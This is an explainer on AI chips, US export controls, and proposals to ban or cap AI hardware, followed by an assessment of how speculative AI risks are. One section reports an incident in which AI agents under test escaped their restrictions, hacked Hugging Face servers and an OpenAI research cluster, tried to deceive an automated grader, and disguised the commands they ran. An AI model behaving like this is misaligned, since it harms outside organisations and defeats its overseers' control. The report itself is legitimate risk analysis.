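# Banning AI chips now: the case from uncertain risks and the cost to people's wellbeing

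## AI chips and why governments consider limiting them

AI chips are processors for the calculations that train and run large artificial intelligence models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, and the amount of computing power ("compute") a developer can buy has become one of the main limits on what its models can do. The United States has restricted foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, and the European Union and California have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to go much further and prohibit the chips, or cap how many anyone may hold, before AI systems become too dangerous to control. Critics answer that a ban would cause real losses to prevent a speculative danger.

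### What the chips do

Almost all current AI uses neural networks. A neural network consists largely of very large tables of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying the input by these numbers and adding up the results, billions of times over. A laptop's central processor has a few powerful cores that carry out varied instructions, mostly one after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits neural networks better because it has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs.

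An AI chip differs mainly in degree from the graphics processor (GPU) in a games console. By the manufacturers' figures, the GPU in Sony's PlayStation 5 performs roughly 20 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 1,000 trillion. The H100 also has five times the memory, moves data in and out of it about seven times faster, and has high-speed links that let many chips work as one machine. Those links matter as much as raw speed, because a single chip is far too slow to train a leading model.

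In training, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the parameters after each batch. The total work, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of passes over it. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak rate, which is fairly typical for large runs, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take almost 800 years on one chip, or 29 days on 10,000. The chips have to exchange results continually, so developers put them close together.

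Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, takes far less compute per request than training does. But every word of every answer requires another pass through the model's parameters, so a provider needs chips for as long as it has customers. Memory is often the bottleneck. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes an H100 holds. Training and inference use much the same hardware, so a government that removed AI chips would stop existing services as well as new training runs, whereas a limit on training compute would leave finished models running.

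### Where the chips come from

Chip production begins with lithography machines, which print tiny patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, while Tokyo Electron in Japan and a few American firms sell other essential tools. Fabrication plants, or foundries, use these machines to make chips. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

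An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Packaging firms join the memory to the processor. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, designs the processors, writes the software that programmers use with them, and sells the finished product, but it owns no large foundry. AMD is its closest American rival. Most of the chips end up in the data centres of large cloud companies or of "neoclouds", smaller firms whose main business is renting out GPUs. Many AI developers train their models on hardware they don't own.

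### Why compute is easier to govern than software

The now familiar argument for starting with hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities and institutes. They credit Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can pass on without losing it, whereas a chip is a physical object with a manufacturer and a location. They argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and has a concentrated supply chain, four properties that events since February 2024 have tested.

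The largest AI training sites can still be detected because they house thousands of chips and draw conspicuous amounts of electricity. Individual chips are harder to track. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* described allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Nvidia has since announced that neoclouds (specialist AI cloud providers) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets it verify a processor's location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the software covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, which is a small share of what Nvidia sells.

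Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse a customer and a customs officer can stop a shipment, neither of which works on a file. The record since 2024 fits this theory less well, because Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared to be free to rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounted, and those countries became leading importers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from American regulators that renting out computing capacity fell outside their rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The government could therefore keep the chips out of China while their output crossed the border over the internet.

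Regulators have had more success measuring computation. US rules grade chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000. But TPP and FLOP measure arithmetic, while the concern is capability. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of their own approach, along with specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. As algorithms improve, developers can stay under a fixed threshold and still build models that once required exceeding it.

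The supply chain remains very concentrated at ASML and TSMC, but China has become more competitive in chip design. A former congressman who opposes further export controls wrote in Townhall (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier. He blamed earlier American restrictions for giving Huawei the opening. The figure comes from an advocate, and it doesn't show how far each chip falls short of Nvidia's. Still, Sastry and colleagues had named this kind of decoupling as a risk of any attempt to control compute.

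The paper argues that control over compute can help governments see who is building advanced AI, influence which systems get built, and enforce rules against reckless development. It does not argue for a ban, and its authors disagree about which measures would be desirable. It recommends that governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone and reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting before any harm has occurred.

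### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Export controls are the most developed body of law on AI chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad set in October 2022 and strengthened it a year later, to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips or make chips with military value. Later rules applied further up the supply chain. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls on chip-making equipment. The same package added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' analysis, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for foundries and packaging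 firms to check the chips they handle.

The rules have not only tightened. Until January 2026 the Bureau presumed that it would refuse any licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. An exporter must certify, among other things, that:

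- American customers will face no delay, and no foundry capacity that would have served them will go to the Chinese order;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- the buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote access;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips, by sampling each batch, before they leave.

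The United States also charges a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips that pass through it on their way to China. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee found the Bureau had approved the transfer of 879,868 chips to China-linked companies by 11 May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Many of the approved chips never reached their buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Beijing restricted imports to favour domestic processors, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting entry, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping.

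On 19 November 2026 the government moved to restrict access to rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries access to a "significant volume" of computing power. (Following an executive order, the official text uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not AI that surpasses humans.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 750 H100s. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed above, 750 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

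A foreign data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold before the rule took effect also needs a licence and has 90 days to obtain one, though the Bureau exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, the repeal also removed a control on the export of model weights (a model's trained parameters), so US export law has for now moved back towards controlling hardware.

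Officials disagree about whether existing restrictions are enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November interview that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to add three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips a generation beyond the H200 for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require a tracking mechanism on exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making tools.

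Training thresholds, by contrast, apply to developers of any nationality and don't restrict chip sales. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

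The United States has no federal equivalent. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill to set federal minimum safeguards for powerful models, was still in draft in late November 2026.

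None of these rules limits how many AI chips the world produces. An American company may buy as many as it can pay for, and a developer that complies with EU and California law may train as large a model as its hardware allows. The stated reasons for the export rules are also narrower than those for a ban. The Bureau cites weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation by foreign adversaries, while advocates of a ban fear the technology in anyone's hands, including its makers'. Current rules govern who may buy the most powerful chips and what the largest developers must disclose. A law forbidding the chips themselves would go further, which raises the questions of what would justify it and who would be worse off under it.

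## What the proposed bans would forbid

A government that wants to restrict AI through hardware can stop developers from training models above a certain size, restrict what people do with the chips they have, limit how many chips anyone may own, or close the factories that make them. "Banning AI chips" may refer to any of these four measures, but some would burden people far more than others. A ban on large training runs would leave every chip in place, whereas a ban on production would eventually affect people who have never trained a model. Since 2025, researchers and politicians have put forward at least six proposals that together cover all four.

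### Limits on capability and training

The least restrictive proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Governments would track AI chips and cap how capable new models may be, then gradually raise the cap. Tracking wouldn't stop anyone from buying chips, and developers could still train models below the cap. The plan would ban new open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and it allows for possible limits on consumer hardware later.

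Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer operations, which weakens a ceiling on compute but not one on capability. A capability ceiling is harder to enforce, though. An inspector can estimate the size of a training run while it is under way from the number of chips and how long they have been running. To judge whether a model is too capable, someone has to test it, and everyone has to agree beforehand on what "too capable" means.

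Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a blunter measure on 23 September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause the development of "advanced AI" until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' summary counts a system as advanced if its training took 10^25 operations or more. The EU requires developers of systems that size to assess and reduce risks rather than stop development. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about twice the threshold.

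The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already substantially narrowed their definition of superintelligence. Their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's models already match people at a fairly broad range of tasks, so that wording might have covered existing products. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

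The pause would start at once and last until the new department is fully staffed and has set its rules, so a Senate slow to confirm officials could prolong it for years. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would also have to submit plans before they begin work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

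Roll Call's reporter also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes a weaker provision, in which self-modification is a warning sign for the department to watch for. Developers' own tests have found current models deceiving people, so a flat ban might cover models already on sale.

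Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the press release calls the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which he said could lead to medical breakthroughs. Developers could still build smaller models, and because the pause applies to development, companies could apparently keep running large models they had already released. The sponsors mention export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad, but none of the reported provisions would stop an American from making, buying or owning a chip.

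The bill is unlikely to pass soon. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, though individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaigner who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". If the bill is still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it to keep it alive.

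### A freeze on data centres

Sanders had already introduced a bill that would restrict hardware more directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 25 March 2026. From the day it became law, it would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States, including work already under way. Existing data centres could keep running with the chips they have.

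The definition of an AI data centre is broader than the title suggests. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Twenty megawatts would power roughly 14,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including supporting equipment. Read literally, the second test also covers large scientific supercomputers. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses liquid cooling and draws around 30 megawatts.

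To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more further laws and say expressly in them that the moratorium is over. Those laws would have to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centres don't raise household electricity bills, harm the environment or take public subsidies;
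- the communities affected can approve or reject each project, and the jobs it creates are union jobs.

Most of these requirements have nothing to do with superintelligence. Even if Congress were entirely satisfied about catastrophic risk, it would still have to settle labour policy and electricity prices before anyone could build data centres. Meanwhile, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water use, noise and wages. Local votes on data centres in November 2026 were also mainly about power bills and noise. A town that rejects a data centre may spare its residents the noise, but the developer can install the same chips elsewhere.

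The bill's export clause comes closest to a limit on chip sales. It would stop American exports of semiconductors, and of computers and other products that contain them, to any country without comparable laws, if the buyer meant to use them in an AI data centre or to train or run models at scale. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the clause would cut off most foreign buyers, including allies, whereas the present controls are aimed mainly at China. Companies could still export games consoles, which people don't buy for those uses.

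### Limits on who may hold chips

Both of Sanders's bills would bind only the United States and those who trade with it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would eventually cover as many countries as possible. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge might take decades.

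Under the draft, the coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and would cover models that were behind the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another with that much compute. The stated reason for the low limit is that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. The coalition could revise the thresholds, and might have to as algorithms improve.

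To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police in the coalition would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The draft requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and to keep it in a monitored facility. Factories could continue to make AI chips, but the coalition would track each new one and control exports of chips and chipmaking inputs. Running existing models would stay legal, so inspectors would first determine whether a cluster was doing that or training a new model.

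The draft also forbids research on algorithms that advance AI towards superintelligence and on methods that would make violations harder to detect. Limits on chips cannot prevent this research, because developing a more efficient way to train AI takes very little hardware. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign soon, as they say the political will does not yet exist. They propose a series of intermediate stages leading up to the full agreement.

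Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, would set an even lower limit for private owners. They argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, and they have since suggested making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. They chose eight as a round figure and did not calculate it. They concede that a limit this low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, but accept this because they think setting it too high would be fatal. They also want a ban on AI research.

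The difference between eight and 16 chips is small in computing terms. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and eight would need ten. An ordinary household has far less computing power than either, since matching eight H100s would take some 400 PlayStation 5 consoles. The suggestion leaves a good deal for legislators to settle. Yudkowsky and Soares give no starting date or penalty, and they don't say how the law should count rented chips or chips that several people own together.

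### Closing the factories

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, proposed the broadest ban in April 2026. Governments would remove existing AI chips and shut down the industry that makes them. The industry is easy to find because it depends on TSMC and ASML, on the German firm Zeiss for the optics in ASML's machines, and on a few mines in North Carolina for most of its very pure quartz. Krueger prefers an international commitment in which the United States and China agree first and each country can check on the others.

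Governments would compensate the companies they closed. They would also buy back unaccounted-for chips from anyone who came forward with them, perhaps at well above the market price. To stop the industry from restarting, they might monitor people who used to work in it. Krueger's proposal includes no legislative text, no date for ending production, and no definition of the chips that would have to be eliminated.

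How much consumers would lose depends on that missing definition. Krueger thinks they could give up a decade of progress in AI hardware and lose little except AI itself, because phones and laptops have barely improved in that time. He may be right about the improvement, but a ban could still affect whether people can buy these devices. TSMC's advanced plants also make processors for phones, laptops and games consoles. TSMC makes the main processor for the PlayStation 5, which went on sale in 2020. If governments closed every plant capable of making a good AI chip, Sony would have to redesign the console around a chip that an older plant could make, or stop producing it. If they closed only the lines that make AI chips, consumers would lose much less, but the plants would remain and could restart those lines.

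### Which of the proposals are chip bans

Only Krueger's proposal is an unqualified chip ban, in the sense of a legal prohibition on making, selling or owning AI chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid owning more than a small number of chips unless they are monitored. Similarly, the MIRI draft would let a university or company hold thousands of chips if it registered them and let inspectors in. That draft is better described as a cap on training compute, combined with compulsory registration. The data-centre bill would forbid construction and some exports, the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid developing certain models, and Plan A would limit what models can do.

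Five hypothetical cases in the United States illustrate these differences: a gamer who owns a PlayStation 5, a hobbyist who has nine H100s, a university laboratory that has 64 H100s, a hospital that rents AI services from a cloud company, and a frontier developer that trains the most capable models.

| Proposal | Gamer | Hobbyist, nine H100s | University laboratory, 64 H100s | Hospital renting cloud AI | Frontier developer |
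|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | No limit at first | Keeps the chips, probably tracked | Keeps the chips, probably tracked; trains below the ceiling | Keeps its service | Trains only below the ceiling |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected in practice | Probably keeps existing models; new advanced ones need federal approval | Stops developing models of 10^25 operations or more; later needs a charter |
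| Data-centre moratorium | Unaffected | Unaffected | Keeps the chips; may be unable to upgrade | Keeps its service, but the provider can't add capacity | Trains at existing sites; can't expand |
| MIRI draft agreement | Unaffected | Keeps the chips; needs approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP | Must register and accept monitoring; needs approval for the same runs | Keeps existing models | Can't train above 10^24 FLOP; can run existing models |
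| Yudkowsky and Soares | Unaffected | Must give up one chip or accept monitoring | Probably must accept monitoring | Probably keeps existing models | Must accept monitoring and stop AI research |
| Krueger | Keeps the console; may be unable to replace it | Hands over the chips for payment | Hands over the chips, probably for payment | Loses the service | Loses its chips |

The Sanders–Casar bill would not affect the laboratory, because its 64 H100s would take more than 12 years to perform 10^25 operations. Under the MIRI draft, the laboratory would reach the level that requires approval in four and a half days, and the hobbyist would reach it in about a month. A researcher who trains only small models might therefore hardly notice the Sanders–Casar bill but have to deal with the MIRI draft every week. The moratorium's effect is harder to predict. Sixty-four H100s draw about 90 kilowatts,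 far below 20 megawatts, so whether the university could add more would depend on how a court interpreted "at scale".

The hospital would keep its present service under every proposal except Krueger's. Under the other five, its main loss would be future improvement, because better models would arrive late or never. The moratorium would also prevent it from adding capacity. All six would constrain the frontier developer. The effect on the gamer depends almost entirely on whether a government restricts only AI chips or also closes the plants that make other advanced processors.

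## What makes a risk speculative, and what the evidence shows

Critics of a chip ban often call the danger from AI speculative, and many supporters accept the word but argue that governments should act anyway. People use "speculative" to mean at least four things: that a harm has never happened, that nobody can measure its probability, that experts disagree about it, or that nobody has shown how it would happen. Three older dangers show that a risk can be speculative in any of these senses and still deserve attention.

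### Four meanings of "speculative"

No asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation has struck the Earth in recorded history, but scientists can estimate the chance of such a strike fairly well. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often a large one should occur from the relationship between size and frequency. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across will strike in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. Despite these low odds, governments pay for telescopes to look for such asteroids.

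Pandemics have happened many times and doctors understand how they spread, but nobody can say with much confidence how likely one worse than Covid-19 is in the next ten years. Few recorded outbreaks have been on that scale, and most of those happened before mass air travel. Governments stockpile vaccines without an agreed estimate of how likely such a pandemic is.

Nuclear winter has never happened either, and experts also disagree about the mechanism. The theory is that cities burning after a nuclear war would send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Climate modellers dispute how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise, and nobody can test the whole sequence without a war. There is better evidence that particles in the upper atmosphere can cool the climate and damage harvests. After Mount Tambora erupted in 1815,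 the particles it threw up cooled the northern hemisphere, and crops failed the following summer. The modellers' disagreement is a poor reason to ignore the risk, because the outcomes they dispute include severe famine.

A risk that is speculative in all four senses is harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor mention alien invasion, which governments sensibly ignore. Human extinction through AI is also speculative in all four senses, but as with nuclear winter, researchers can test some of the steps. In the usual account, developers build superintelligence, it acts against their wishes, people fail to stop it, and everyone dies. The events of 2026 provide a lot of evidence about how fast AI is improving and whether it stays within its instructions. They provide much less about whether people could regain control, and almost none about whether everyone would die if they couldn't.

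### Which harms have already happened

The harms that advocates of a ban fear differ greatly in how speculative they now are.

| Feared harm | Has it happened? | Can anyone measure its probability? | Do experts agree that it is serious? | Is the mechanism known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for fraud or hacking | Yes | Roughly, from past cases | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse to cause mass deaths | No | No | Mostly | In part |
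| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Yes | Only in tests | Yes | In part |
| Extreme concentration of power | Not through AI | No | In part | In part |
| Human extinction | No | No | No | A few steps only |

Criminals already use AI for fraud and hacking. Nobody is known to have killed large numbers of people with its help, though it is fairly clear how someone could. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

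Dictators have seized power many times without AI, so the speculative part is what AI would add. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no state, company or branch of government can vastly out-think the others. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that technology companies gaining an outsized share of power is "no longer 'speculative'". He is right about large technology companies, but their present power is far less than one company or government would have if it controlled most of the economy.

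Extinction is the most speculative harm on the list. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied three ways in which AI might cause it: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that all three would require human action and face significant constraints, but that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The study suggests that those three routes would be difficult, but it can't assess routes that nobody has thought of.

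### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence about unauthorised behaviour comes from July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it applies to released products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. They got around both restrictions and used a shared message board to divide up work.

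Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the company connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant.

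The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating, but they concluded that the automated grader would also check how they had got them, so they kept looking for ways to satisfy or deceive it. The grader did not check this, and the attack gained them nothing.

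In the reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but gave its goal as a reason to go on. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the independent investigators examined, an agent disguised which command it was running. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune's July report suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The published reasoning makes that hard to maintain for all of them.

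Two staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days in all at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the agents' later takeover of the research cluster. METR has since called for investigations to establish what causes such behaviour and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

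OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents make loss of control much less speculative. In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents worked together against the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took days to notice. But the agents showed no sign of wanting to harm people, and none is known to have remained on outside computers after OpenAI responded. The company stopped the tests and locked away the parameters of the main model responsible.

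The Los Angeles Times column blames the people in charge, who it says weren't paying attention, and OpenAI's own account largely supports this. That is not very reassuring, because the people who want a ban worry about careless developers as well as the models. In the usual argument that AI could cause extinction, an AI could do great harm without hating anyone, by pursuing some other goal and treating people as obstacles, which is roughly how these agents treated Hugging Face's security.

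### Longer tasks and faster research

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In its January 2026 table, that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR warned in May that its tasks do not give reliable results above 16 hours, so nobody knows exactly how long a task the newest models can handle.

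Chan and colleagues note that the measured length of tasks AI can complete at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 has doubled about every three. They say that if the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take an expert several months. This forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the length would reach just over one working month by June 2028 if it doubled every seven months, about nine working months if it doubled every four, and almost four working years if it doubled every three.

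These figures cover tidy tasks with a clear measure of success, and models still fail half the time on tasks of the stated length. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good test results don't always make people more productive at work. Longer tasks matter to the argument about extinction because an AI that can't work for long without help can't carry out a long plan against anyone. The measurements show that this limitation is disappearing quickly, but they don't test what a model would do with the ability to work longer on its own.

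The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, is about what would happen if AI took over AI research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as senior researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. It reviews existing evidence and presents a simple mathematical model, but reports no new experiments. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1 per cent in March.

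The fear is of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI and compresses years of progress into months. In the model, *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software has the same effect as adding researchers, so in the model *E* is assumed to grow in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, but slows down if *r* is below 1, even though all research is automated.

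Chan and colleagues take their values from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated *r* from historical data in three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1, at which progress fades. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its present pace after about 17 months.

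That calculation leaves out several obstacles, which the paper discusses separately. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if those experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, better software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on this is mixed. The historical data also come from years when developers were buying far more chips, which may make software progress look easier than it was. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

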